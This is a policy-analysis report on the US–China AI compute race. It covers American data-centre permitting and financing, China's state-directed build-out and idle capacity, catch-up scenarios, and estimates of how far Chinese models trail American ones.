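A blocked data center would reduce American compute only if its chips could not be installed elsewhere in the country. A company that can't build in one county will usually look for another, so the main effect is delay. If sites became hard to find across the country, more of the chips would go abroad.

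### What Washington can speed up

The federal government has tried to shorten the permit process, mostly where federal agencies make the decisions. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and offer federal land to build them on. The Energy Department named four candidate sites the same month.

Anthropic recommended similar steps in a paper at the time. It proposed leasing land from the Defense and Energy Departments, which would avoid state and local zoning. It also proposed a single "programmatic" study of the environmental effects that data centres share, so that each project would need only a shorter review. It suggested using federal partnerships to avoid long state reviews of transmission lines, and requiring utilities to connect projects critical to national security.

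These measures would have limited effect on a project like Jupiter. An executive order can't change the terms of a state's air permit or make a state land commissioner grant a right of way. Even on federal land, a private gas plant normally needs an air permit.

Congress has more power. A permitting bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, was still pending there in mid-October 2026, when Heatmap used Jupiter as a test case to examine whether the bill would help the largest data centres. Faster federal reviews could help with Jupiter's pipeline, but Congress would have to change how the Clean Air Act divides work between the federal government and the states to help with the air permit.

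FERC has gone furthest on gas. In October it proposed making it easier to approve pipelines and gas export projects (Howland, 2026, *FERC proposes easing regulatory pathway for gas pipeline, LNG projects*). Its chair, Laura Swett, argues that projects without major effects on pipeline operations or customers shouldn't face unnecessary scrutiny (Law360, *FERC Chair Maintains Push To Fast-Track Gas Pipeline Work*). In November FERC unanimously approved a group of major gas projects.

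Faster federal approval may also move the dispute to the courts. Torrez objects to the pipeline review because it was short, and a court could still send it back. A federal law overriding local zoning would remove one obstacle but would be unpopular in the many places that have just voted for more local control.

### What independent courts are worth to builders

American courts can protect builders as well as delay them. If Prologis wins its case in Trenton, other developers will know that a city can't cancel a valid permit after they have spent millions relying on it. That would make it safer to invest in a building that will take years to pay for itself. The construction argument, however, treats courts mainly as a source of delay, and the writer Dan Wang similarly contrasts a China of engineers with an America of lawyers.

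Contracts also make risks easier to predict. Oracle's notice was bad news for Jupiter's developer, but the contract already set out what would happen if events outside the parties' control delayed the project. Lenders can estimate such a risk in advance and charge for it, which would be harder if an official could rewrite the contract.

Public permit reviews also protect residents. At Jupiter, Oracle promised to cut emissions after the new pollution estimates became public, while the permit was still undecided. Oracle would have had less reason to do so if the permit had been approved quickly and in private.

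New Mexico's Supreme Court suspended the air permit process for at least two weeks over challenges that it then rejected. Two weeks is short for a multi-year project, but the suspension also disrupted the hearing schedule, and the process still had problems two months later. A court with more capacity could hear urgent cases sooner and keep its power to stop an unlawful permit.

Federal policy on trade and technology gives investors and allies less confidence. In 2025 Washington reversed both its worldwide chip-licensing rule and its halt to H20 sales within months. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a worse shock to customers of American AI companies in June 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed licences before any foreign person could use its two most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American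 ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts.

The government had legal authority for this, and it may sometimes need to act quickly on a security threat. But the rule of law requires that people can know the rules and challenge them in court. American courts sometimes restrain trade policy. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind many of the president's tariffs did not authorise them. Courts scrutinise export controls much less, because Congress exempted them from most of the usual court review of agency decisions. A New Mexico resident may therefore have a better chance of delaying a data centre than a foreign company has of keeping the AI service it paid for.

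Abrupt changes could weaken the American lead by making allies less willing to depend on it. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries negotiate guaranteed access and keep *open-weight* models, which users can download and run themselves, as a backup. Chinese companies now lead in those models. Beijing can be just as unpredictable, and it kept out most of Nvidia's H200 chips, but the United States can't claim predictability as an advantage if its allies have to prepare to lose access suddenly.

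### Whether public consent makes building last

Some delay may be worthwhile if it wins public support. The developer in Trenton got its permits under valid rules, but after the vote it had to go to court to keep them. A local activist, Lorie Blankenship, complained that residents should have had a say in approving the site. If developers and officials had resolved the worries about noise, water and air pollution first, construction might have started later but been at less risk from a vote.

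In Bethlehem, representatives of Boyle Construction said they would voluntarily meet as many of the new zoning requirements as possible, although the old rules apply to the project. The company also plans to keep the construction and maintenance work local. Residents still opposed the plan despite these concessions.

Pethokoukis doubts that public hostility will stop the AI build-out. In *Faster, Please!* he compares this hostility with the opposition to nuclear power in the 1970s, and argues that nuclear power declined as much for economic reasons as for lack of public support. Investors are still putting money into AI, so he expects opposition to make construction slower and more expensive but not to end it.

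For the next few years, the leading AI companies can probably find enough sites even if many counties refuse them, because they need only a few dozen large ones and the United States has more than 3,000 counties. But few counties have enough gas, land and grid capacity for a gigawatt site, and those that do will host one site after another. Local consent matters most in those counties, because a company that angers residents with its first building may not get permission for the next.

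## State direction in China and private finance in the United States

Many American counties are trying to keep data centres out, while Chinese towns and counties compete to attract them. Some of these Chinese localities have won new projects that major cities wanted, as Chen (2026) reported in *Backlash vs boom*. Chinese officials want data centres because national plans call for them and because their superiors reward visible investment. This eagerness to build is a strength in the construction argument, but the same incentives have left many Chinese data centres half empty.

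### How a plan becomes a data centre

The Chinese government sets targets for computing capacity and chooses which regions will host data centres. A three-year plan from 2021 called for 200 exaflops of computing capacity and for companies to use 60 percent of data centre racks, according to Hanso. In February 2022 the government launched *East Data, West Compute*, a project with eight regional hubs and ten clusters of data centres. The project directs training, storage and other work that can tolerate a short delay to western regions, which have cheap land and surplus wind and solar power. Tasks that need an instant response, such as autonomous driving, stay near the eastern cities.

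Hub status brings investment and better access to networks, but also strict targets for utilisation, efficiency and clean power, according to *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Star. New data centres in the hubs must get more than 80 percent of their electricity from renewable sources, though they can meet the rule by buying certificates. *The Race to Power AI* (2026), an article in the state magazine Beijing Review, cites an estimate that coal still generates about 70 percent of the electricity Chinese data centres use.

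China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for a single national computing network, according to *“十五五”开局之年推进算力网建设观察* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua. In July 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planner, forecast that computing networks would attract 4 trillion yuan (about $590 billion) of new investment over those five years. The figure is not a budget, and the NDRC's spokesperson said that most of the money would come from companies, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). Another NDRC official had said in June that market forces would be decisive, according to *国家发改委谈全国一体化算力网建设* (2026), on the government news site China.com.cn.

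State-owned companies pay for much of the infrastructure that supports China's data centres. The NDRC expects more than 5 trillion yuan of investment in the power grid by 2030, as Liu (2026) reported in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily. State telephone companies also own about a third of the country's data centre capacity, according to Everlyn and colleagues.

Local officials decide much of what gets built. *全国500座智算中心*, a post on the Chinese technology blog 赛格大道 (2026), explains why they keep building when so much capacity is idle. Beijing wants China to be self-sufficient in computing, but a city can more easily report what a data centre cost and how many racks it holds than prove that it has contributed to that goal. An official can therefore meet every target with a data centre that no company wants to rent space in, because companies care about how reliably the chips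 run and what each answer costs.

Beijing also presses companies to use Chinese chips. On a tour of data centres in May 2026, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang called for self-reliance and for domestic hardware that is easy to use rather than merely usable, according to Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang tours data centers to push compute buildout* (2026). Officials went as far as keeping most of Nvidia's H200s out of the country.

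### Ulanqab, from potatoes to data centres

Ulanqab, a city of fewer than 2 million people in Inner Mongolia, used to call itself China's potato capital. Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) reports that Alibaba's cloud company opened its first project there in 2020, before the national scheme began. The scheme then made the city's data centre parks part of the Horinger cluster. A VNET manager who scouted the area in 2022 remembered it as desolate and prone to sandstorms. Xinhua's *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub* (2026) reports that VNET's first phase opened in October 2024.

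Demand for computing in Ulanqab had already taken off when the city published its own three-year computing plan in 2025. Alibaba ran out of capacity there after late 2023. By the end of 2025 the city had attracted 84 data centre projects with a planned investment of more than 500 billion yuan ($74 billion).

Chinese state media describe the government as taking the lead. In Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026), the analyst Ma Jihua said that "the government drew up a plan" and private companies followed with their own money. That account fits VNET better than Alibaba. The manager of Alibaba's local data centre called low electricity prices the most decisive factor and also mentioned the need to be close to customers, according to Chen's *Ulanqab Turns Into China's Top AI Data Center Hub*.

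Electricity costs about 0.30 yuan per kilowatt-hour in Ulanqab and 0.60 to 0.70 yuan on the east coast, according to *Ulaanqab emerges as AI computing hub* (2026) in China Daily, another state newspaper. For a constant load of one gigawatt, the difference is 2.6 to 3.5 billion yuan a year, or roughly $400 million to $500 million. Alibaba's manager puts the saving at 5 billion yuan, but that would require an eastern price of nearly 0.90 yuan.

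Cheap power matters more in China than the American experience suggests. Epoch AI estimates that each Ascend 950DT costs $20,000 and uses 1.8 kilowatts, so a gigawatt of these Huawei chips costs about $11 billion. Over four years, Ulanqab's electricity discount would save an amount equal to roughly a sixth of that. The share would be smaller for Nvidia's chips, which cost more per kilowatt.

Only a small share of Ulanqab's operating and planned data centre capacity is drawing power. The city's computing industry used 4.3 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, and Xinhua reports an estimate of 9 billion for 2026. The 2026 estimate equals an average of about 1 gigawatt, or about 8 percent of the 12.5 gigawatts that the city's operating and planned data centres totalled in June 2026, according to 赛格大道. Trivium China found a similar share for Inner Mongolia as a whole, where projects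 in operation account for 7.46 percent of the 731.1 billion yuan of planned investment.

Finishing the rest of the plan would take a great many chips. Inner Mongolia had 277 exaflops of AI compute in May, or roughly 280,000 H100e if officials used 16-bit figures. If compute grew in line with investment, the full plan would bring the region to about 3.7 million H100e. That increase would equal almost four years of Huawei's output at the 2026 rate, and seven other hubs also need chips.

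### The case for the engineering state

In *Breakneck* (2025), Dan Wang calls China an engineering state whose leaders treat construction as the answer to most problems. He calls the United States a lawyerly society that is good at stopping projects, including useful ones. For example, he found better infrastructure in Guizhou, a poor south-western province and another of the eight hubs, than in much richer American states.

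Wang's thesis fits electricity best. An American developer has to negotiate for power at each site, whereas in Ulanqab's main technology park the government is developing wind and solar farms and will distribute the power among the data centres. Data centres can also use surplus power, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) observes that Beijing is steering them towards places where wind and solar farms produce more than the grid can absorb.

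A state company can also build before there are customers. A private investor would hesitate to pay for a long power line to empty grassland, but Li (2026) reported in the Global Times article *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* that China had 43 ultra-high-voltage lines in service by July 2026. If good Chinese chips arrive in quantity, empty halls and spare power lines will let companies install them quickly. Idle capacity is therefore a kind of insurance, but it is expensive because cooling systems age and a hall designed for today's chips may not suit later ones.

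Chinese officials can also override objections. In The Star's *China goes rural with data centres in quest to power AI* (2026), residents near the data centres in Guizhou praised the new roads and jobs to AFP. Their praise may well have been sincere, but the government tightly controls dissent, so a reporter would struggle to find opponents even if there were many. Wang gives the one-child policy and the long Covid lockdowns as examples of what an engineering state can do to people who can't refuse.

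The coordination is less complete than state media suggest. The NDRC admitted in June that blockages remained between grid and computing plans, including over pricing. Bloomberg reports that in some parts of China, connecting a data centre to the grid takes longer than building it. In Ulanqab, officials expect the surrounding wind and solar sites to produce more than 30 billion kilowatt-hours a year, an average of 3.4 gigawatts. Xinhua reports that this would cover future growth in demand, but the 12.5 gigawatts of operating and planned data centres would need more than three times as much at full power.

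### How much of the capacity sits idle

People measure data-centre idleness in different ways, and the results are easy to confuse. *中国算力过剩是个伪命题* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha, distinguishes five measures: whether racks contain equipment, whether the equipment is on, how hard the chips work, how much of that work advances a training run, and whether anyone pays for it. The article questions a widely repeated estimate that 80 percent of Chinese data centres are idle, because the estimate mixes ordinary data centres with those built for AI.

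| What researchers measured | Rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Racks in use at the Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei clusters | 34 to 41% | Hanso |
| Share of available chip-hours used nationally, 2025 | 36.8% | 赛格大道 |
| Average use of compute in AI data centres | about 30% | Guancha |
| One western site with about 1,000 chips: racks filled | under 50% | Guancha |
| The same site: use of the installed servers | under 30% | Guancha |

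The last two rates multiply, so if half the racks hold servers and those servers work 30 percent of the time, the site delivers 15 percent of its full capacity. The site costs more than 30 million yuan a year to run.

The national figure comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, which counted 3.8 billion available chip-hours in 2025. Customers used 1.4 billion of them. A chip available all year provides 8,760 hours, so the total represents only about 430,000 chips, but China had bought 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20s alone. The count therefore can't include most of the chips at the big technology companies, which are probably much busier. Alibaba's chief executive has said that almost none of its cloud chips are idle, although Alibaba sells computing and has good reason to say so.

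These figures also put an upper bound on how much compute China is wasting. The unused hours amount to about 270,000 idle chips. If those chips were as fast as Huawei's average chip of 2026, they would add about 160,000 H100e, or 9 percent of ChinaTalk's estimate for all the compute inside China. The 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong would add almost four times as much. Beijing's import policy may therefore keep more compute out of use than its badly planned data centres, which mostly waste money.

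Many of China's data centres are in the wrong place or duplicate one another. Local governments and companies put 458 AI data centre projects out to tender in 2024, and one county in Shandong planned a centre costing 1.5 billion yuan. Connecting distant centres is also expensive. Hanso reports that a private line carrying one gigabit a second costs about 160,000 yuan a month and can account for 75 percent of the cost of some computing jobs. Data from the Qingyang cluster travel west to Lanzhou before going to the eastern cities. Many western centres have ended up storing data rather than processing them.

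Differences in hardware make the spare capacity harder to share. A job written for Nvidia's chips won't run on Huawei's without changes to the software, and some centres have only ordinary processors, which are too slow to do the work of AI chips. Yet customers can't get enough good chips. 赛格大道 puts Chinese demand for domestic AI chips at 4.2 million or more in 2026, and the output of SMIC's best production lines at 2.6 million.

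### Beijing's attempts to fix it

Beijing has known about the glut for years. In 2025 the NDRC began a nationwide review, and the government started planning a state-run cloud service to sell surplus computing power, according to a Reuters report in the Malay Mail (2025). BTW Media's *China reins in data centre boom with national cloud platform* reports that the NDRC also set minimum utilisation rates and barred local governments from small projects. Zhongwei now pays builders subsidies only after they have found customers and installed the customers' equipment. This is probably the best-designed remedy, because it rewards use instead of construction.

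Large projects now need national approval before construction starts, Bloomberg reports, citing the research firm BNEF. *全国一体化算力监测落地* (2026), in the state newspaper Economic Information Daily, reports that officials announced in September 2026 that a national platform could monitor computing power across the country. They put China's AI compute in June at 2,185 exaflops, measured at 16-bit precision. That is about 2.2 million H100e, and it supports the 16-bit reading of the official total for 2025. It was also 177 percent more than a year earlier, slightly faster than growth worldwide. On these figures China is keeping its share of the world's compute, whereas Epoch AI's data suggest it is losing share. But the official total measures installed capacity, so it rises even if the added chips are not used.

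China's supply of computing power still does not match demand. "Surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time," an executive at a Shanghai network company said in November, according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026). The customers are in regions that lack electricity, not in those where it is cheap. 赛格大道 describes a new western hall designed for 100,000 Chinese chips, with less than a fifth of its racks filled. Even so, companies and local governments had more than 150 data centre projects of at least 100 million yuan each in the first seven months of 2026, according to the state broadcaster CCTV's *利好！40000亿元！投资机会来了* (2026).

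National approval may reduce the number of small, useless centres without preventing large ones. Li reports that Chinese officials project computing centres will use about 800 billion kilowatt-hours in 2030, while BNEF expects 329 billion. If Beijing approves projects based on its own projection and BNEF is right, China will again build too many centres, and they will be much larger.

### Two ways of paying

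America's largest technology companies are spending about $670 billion or more in 2026, mostly on data centres and the equipment inside them. The table compares this with the main Chinese figures, converted at about 6.75 yuan to the dollar.

| Spending | Amount | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Large American technology companies, 2026 | about $670 billion | $670 billion |
| Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, second quarter of 2026 | $20 billion | $80 billion |
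| ByteDance's plan for 2026 | at least 300 billion yuan | $44 billion |
| China Mobile's computing network, first half of 2026 | 15.6 billion yuan | $5 billion |
| NDRC's forecast for all computing networks, 2026–30 | 4 trillion yuan | $118 billion |

The three rows for Chinese companies add up to about $130 billion a year, a little above the NDRC's forecast. American companies spend about five times as much, and more in one year than the NDRC expects China to spend in five. The comparison is rough because some of the American money pays for warehouses or data centres in other countries, and some Chinese companies are missing from the table. China also builds more cheaply. But most of the money goes on chips, and Nvidia's do far more calculations per dollar than Huawei's, so the gap in compute is probably wider than the gap in spending.

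American companies also earn far more from AI. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* put the two American companies' combined revenue at a yearly rate of $105 billion in August, which would mean roughly $10 billion a year for the six Chinese companies. The big Chinese spenders have to cover most of their AI costs with borrowed money or with profits from advertising, games and online shopping.

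Low revenue understates how many people in China use AI. Chinese companies give away much of their service or sell it cheaply to win customers, and they earn some of their money indirectly through cloud contracts, as Bamboo Works' *Where China’s AI models really make money* explains. The chip shortage also limits what they can sell. At a conference covered by Yicai, a Tencent executive said that demand for compute was growing three times as fast as supply. With more chips, Chinese companies would probably earn more, but they would still have to persuade customers to pay American prices.

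### When investors lose confidence

American AI spending depends on investors believing that future revenue will pay for it, and some lost that confidence in autumn 2026. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5 percent, to about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web. 24/7 Wall St. reported in December that the main index of chip companies had lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

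The companies that build most of the data centres have large profits from other businesses, so a fall in share prices doesn't directly stop them from building. The AI labs that rent computing from them are more exposed. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's bill for computing at almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the same quarter. If investors refused to fund such losses, the labs would have to rent less compute, and the cloud companies would then order fewer chips.

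That had not happened by early December. Investors had become more nervous, but they were still willing to invest in AI. On 19 November, two weeks after the Nasdaq's sharp fall, Anthropic raised about $81 billion by selling shares to the public, in what the Associated Press called the biggest such offering ever.

The Chinese state can keep spending when private investors won't, but this protects China less than it seems to, because the biggest Chinese spenders are also private companies. In the second quarter of 2026, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu all spent more cash than their businesses brought in, the first time on record that all three did so at once, Everlyn and colleagues report. The Bank of China has promised the computing industry at least 300 billion yuan of financing by 2030, or about $9 billion a year. State telephone companies could do more, but Beijing would need a much larger programme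 to replace private companies' spending.

China's shortage of chips is its better protection against a loss of capital. If all 1.5 million chips that Huawei makes in 2026 sold for $20,000 each, they would cost $30 billion, less than a quarter of what the main Chinese companies spend in a year, so Chinese spending could fall a long way before Huawei ran out of buyers. Under the smallest-input rule, capital isn't the binding constraint in China, so losing some of it would reduce compute only a little. American companies can buy many more chips, so a loss of capital would soon reduce how much compute they add.

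A fall in confidence would therefore slow American growth more than Chinese growth, but American spending would have to drop by about 80 percent to match China's. Installed chips would keep running, perhaps under new owners, though they lose much of their value within a few years. The larger risk to the American lead is that suppliers would stop expanding. Another bust would make turbine and transformer manufacturers even warier of building factories, leaving the country short of power equipment when demand returned. Nvidia would also look for other buyers, and Chinese companies might be able to rent more of its chips abroad if Washington granted the licences.

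A slump would hurt China more slowly. When an American data centre loses money, its owner's share price falls and the company cuts back. In China much of the loss falls on state companies and local governments' investment firms, which can keep borrowing for years. Guizhou's economy has grown by an average of 7.4 percent a year over the past decade, but its wage growth was the second lowest in the country, and in 2024 it had one of the highest debt burdens of any Chinese province, according to a Taiwanese research institute that AFP quotes. Beijing could order such provinces to keep building through a slump, but they would have less money to buy chips if Chinese factories started making enough of them.

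## How long a lead would last under different assumptions

If Chinese factories start making enough good chips, the American lead in compute will begin to shrink, but it could take many years to disappear. How long it takes depends partly on the size of the lead and mostly on how fast each country's stock of compute grows.

### The catch-up formula

Suppose each country's stock multiplies by a fixed factor every year. The number of years until China draws level is then:

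years = ln(US stock ÷ Chinese stock) ÷ ln(Chinese yearly growth factor ÷ US yearly growth factor)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Epoch's customs data give a starting ratio of 7.2. Epoch AI also finds that the computing power of AI chips sold has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Most of those chips go to the United States, so 2.5 is a reasonable growth factor for the American stock. If China's stock grew 3.5 times a year, it would catch up in about six years:

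ln(7.2) ÷ ln(3.5 ÷ 2.5) ≈ 1.97 ÷ 0.34 ≈ 5.9

The table keeps American growth at 2.5 and varies the other two numbers. Six to one and sixteen to one are the lowest and highest recent estimates, and 2.77 is the growth Chinese officials reported for the year to June 2026.

| China's yearly growth factor | Years from 6 to 1 | Years from 7.2 to 1 | Years from 16 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 or less | never | never | never |
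| 2.77 | 17 | 19 | 27 |
| 3 | 10 | 11 | 15 |
| 3.5 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 4 |

At a Chinese growth factor of 3.5, the lead would last about three years longer under the highest estimate of its size than under the lowest. Lowering the growth factor from 3.5 to 2.77 adds 13 years. Nobody knows either country's growth rate precisely enough to use this formula to predict when the lead would end.

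The six-year example also assumes growth that neither country could sustain. Starting from a world stock of 20 million H100 equivalents, each country would end up with about 3 billion. In Epoch's optimistic scenario, Huawei makes at most 18 million a year by 2030. Even if chips' computing power per watt rose 40 percent a year, the American stock would need around 370 gigawatts of IT power, compared with the country's average electricity output of 500 gigawatts.

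### Varying power, imports and chipmaking

Electricity could slow American growth to well below 2.5 times a year, but it would have to become very scarce before China's own chips matched what the United States adds. Suppose the United States could add only 10 gigawatts of IT power a year, about two-thirds of its 2026 pace. At Colossus 2's 0.85 kilowatts per H100e, that would still run:

10 GW ÷ 0.85 kW ≈ 12 million H100e

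This is over 13 times Huawei's 2026 output.

To see what happens later, one can add up new chips year by year. The following illustration starts at the end of 2026 with 32 million H100e in the United States and 3.6 million in China. The American figure is 72 percent of the 20 million H100e that the world had at the start of the year, plus what 15 gigawatts of new IT power can run. The Chinese figure is the Institute for Progress's count of chips inside the country. The base case makes these assumptions:

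- The United States adds 15 gigawatts of IT power every year, and each year's chips do 40 percent more per watt than the last.
- Chinese factories make 1 million H100e in 2027 and again in 2028, 4 million in 2029 and 15 million in 2030, the middle of Epoch's optimistic range. Output then doubles every year.
- China imports no chips, and no chips wear out.

Each row below changes one assumption.

| Assumption changed | US lead at end of 2030 | Year China passes the US |
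|---|---|---|
| None (base case) | 8.4 to 1 | 2036 |
| China imports 4.5 million H100e a year | 4.9 to 1 | 2036 |
| China imports a quarter as much as the US adds | 3 to 1 | 2035 |
| US adds 10 gigawatts a year | 6.1 to 1 | 2035 |
| US additions grow 40 percent a year to 2030, then stay level | 21 to 1 | 2040 |
| Chinese output reaches only 3 million in 2030 | 20 to 1 | 2041 |
| Chinese output triples yearly after 2030 | 8.4 to 1 | 2034 |
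| Chinese output grows 1.6 times a year after 2030 | 8.4 to 1 | 2044 |
| Chinese output grows 1.4 times a year after 2030 | 8.4 to 1 | never |

How long the American lead lasts depends most on how fast Chinese chipmaking grows after 2030. Under different growth assumptions, the lead could end in 2034 or never. Moving from a pessimistic assumption about American electricity supply to one close to SemiAnalysis's forecast shifts the end date by only about five years. Chip imports barely change it, because they add to China's stock of chips without making its chip industry grow faster.

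Imports matter much more if the important years come before 2030. In the table, they cut the lead at the end of that year from more than eight to one to as little as three to one. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reports a similar calculation by the Institute for Progress for compute added in 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. Smuggling at the usual rate would cut this to 10 times, and large legal sales of advanced chips would cut it to about 2 times.

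The base case is generous to China, with Chinese factories making 960 million H100e a year by 2036, about 40 times Nvidia's output in 2026. Even with steady gains in efficiency, those chips would need roughly 70 to 120 gigawatts of new IT power that year, so China's ability to build power plants quickly would start to matter.

### What a lead in compute is worth in months

More compute has kept producing better AI, but each equal improvement has required a larger increase in compute than the last. Epoch AI's index combines many tests of model ability into one score. The best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. (Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer.) Over the same period, the compute sold each year multiplied. If compute drives the score, each equal gain requires multiplying compute by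 the same factor, so a seven-to-one lead in compute is worth the same number of points however much compute the two countries have.

Both compute and new methods drive progress. Models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year, so adding reasoning accounts for much of the recent pace, though reasoning also uses more compute for each answer. A straight line on an index is also a poor guide to usefulness, since a few points could be the difference between an agent that usually fails at a job and one that usually finishes it.

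If ability depended only on compute, one could convert the American lead into time by asking how long ago the United States had as much compute as China has now. With a ratio of 7.2 and growth of 2.5 times a year:

ln(7.2) ÷ ln(2.5) ≈ 2.2 years

Astral Codex Ten estimates that a tenfold lead in compute is worth one to two years, which implies faster growth. Either way, Chinese models should be more than a year behind, but most measurements show a much smaller gap.

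### How far behind Chinese models are

Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. Several measurements in 2026 were near or below that average. In the spring, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026). In June the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a gap of six months.

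Then in July Moonshot AI, another Beijing company, released Kimi K3. The newsletter Interconnects judged that the gap had fallen to perhaps three to five months. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, went further in a paper titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in one overall ranking and trailed only the two newest American models.

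*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a government evaluation, placed the model significantly below the newest American models on hacking tasks such as exploiting software flaws. Because Kimi K3 is nearly level with American models in some areas and far behind in others, a single number of months can't describe the gap.

Reports that use percentages make the gap look even smaller. Bloomberg Intelligence measured a 6 percent difference in scores in June, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of around 3 percent by October, the lowest on record. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) had already concluded in the spring that the gap had almost completely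 closed.

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show why such percentages mislead. All figures are scores out of 100.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (SMT 2025) | 97.8 | 98.7 | 95.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Exploiting flaws in a web browser's code (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

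Good models have nearly solved the first two tests, so their scores can't differ by much. On the harder two, GLM-5.2 gets about half of GPT-5.5's score. CAISI has never published PortBench, so no developer can have trained on its questions. Z.ai rated GLM-5.2's coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6. An average that includes many easy or public tests will therefore understate the American lead.

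Comparing released models also understates the lead. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April, so a comparison limited to models on general sale would leave it out.

Estimates of the lead can differ even when they come from the same dataset. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, lagged the best closed models by an average of four months in early 2026, and by 8 points on its index. At the usual gain of 14 points a year, 8 points would take seven months. Both estimates can be right if the frontier moves in jumps, because a follower may be much less capable than the last big release even if that release is only a few months old.

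A US lead of three to eight months seems a fair estimate for mid-2026, though the gap may have started to grow since then. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls, Chinese chip systems that are still maturing and a crackdown on distillation. Even if that forecast is right, a nine-month gap would be well within the range since 2023.

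### How followers stay close

In distillation, a developer sends a rival's model a great many questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This saves compute and money because the follower doesn't have to discover good answers by trial and error or pay experts to write them. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this. It considers distillation one of the two main reasons they have kept up, along with smuggled and rented chips.

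A lab can only distil a model it can access, so it usually starts after a rival has released the model. It also needs a fair amount of compute, which is why Anthropic thinks tighter chip controls would hinder distillation as well. American labs can lengthen their lead by keeping their best models private, but then they can't sell them.

Alvin Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society who has worked in technology in both countries for 35 years, doubts that copying explains much of Chinese labs' progress. *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, which he wrote, points out that researchers in China publish more than 40 percent of the world's AI papers, and that about half of AI researchers were born and educated there. He adds that nearly all labs distil other labs' models, including those of labs in their own country, and that the American coding company Cursor built its own model on Moonshot's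 Kimi K2.5. This is good evidence that Chinese labs could do strong work unaided, but it doesn't show how much of their recent progress they owe to American models.

A successful crackdown would help show how much distillation matters. If it matters as much as Anthropic believes, the gap should widen within a release or two of American labs closing the accounts used for it. But Washington restricted rented chips in the same season, so a wider gap in 2027 would have at least two possible causes.

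Methods also spread without anyone copying a model's answers. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* explains that companies learn a lot by talking to a rival's model, reading its documentation and published papers, and hiring its researchers, and gives this as the reason all the big companies in both countries are within about a year of each other. Chinese labs usually publish detailed papers with their models, so American labs learn from them too, and whoever is behind gains the most from the exchange.

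As methods improve, it takes less compute to reach a given level. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any other transformative technology in history. That price is for running models, so it doesn't directly measure what training costs, but better methods lower both. If the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor f each year, and the follower's compute grows by a factor g, the lag becomes:

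lag = ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(g × f)

With a ratio of 7.2, g of 2.5 and an assumed f of 3, the lag falls from 2.2 years to about one. That is still longer than most measured lags, so distillation probably shortens the lag, or else national totals are the wrong thing to compare.

The AI Futures Project argues for the second explanation. It says a lead depends on the compute in a single project, and American compute is divided among several large companies. In its scenario, China puts 10 percent of the world's compute into one national project, while the leading American company has 15 to 20 percent. At a ratio of two to one, the formula above gives a lag of about four months, within the three to six months the group expects through 2028. But China hasn't visibly pooled its compute this way. At the end of 2025, OpenAI alone had around 60 percent as much compute as all Chinese companies combined,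 so concentration can't explain why Chinese models were so close in 2026.

### The case that a lead compounds

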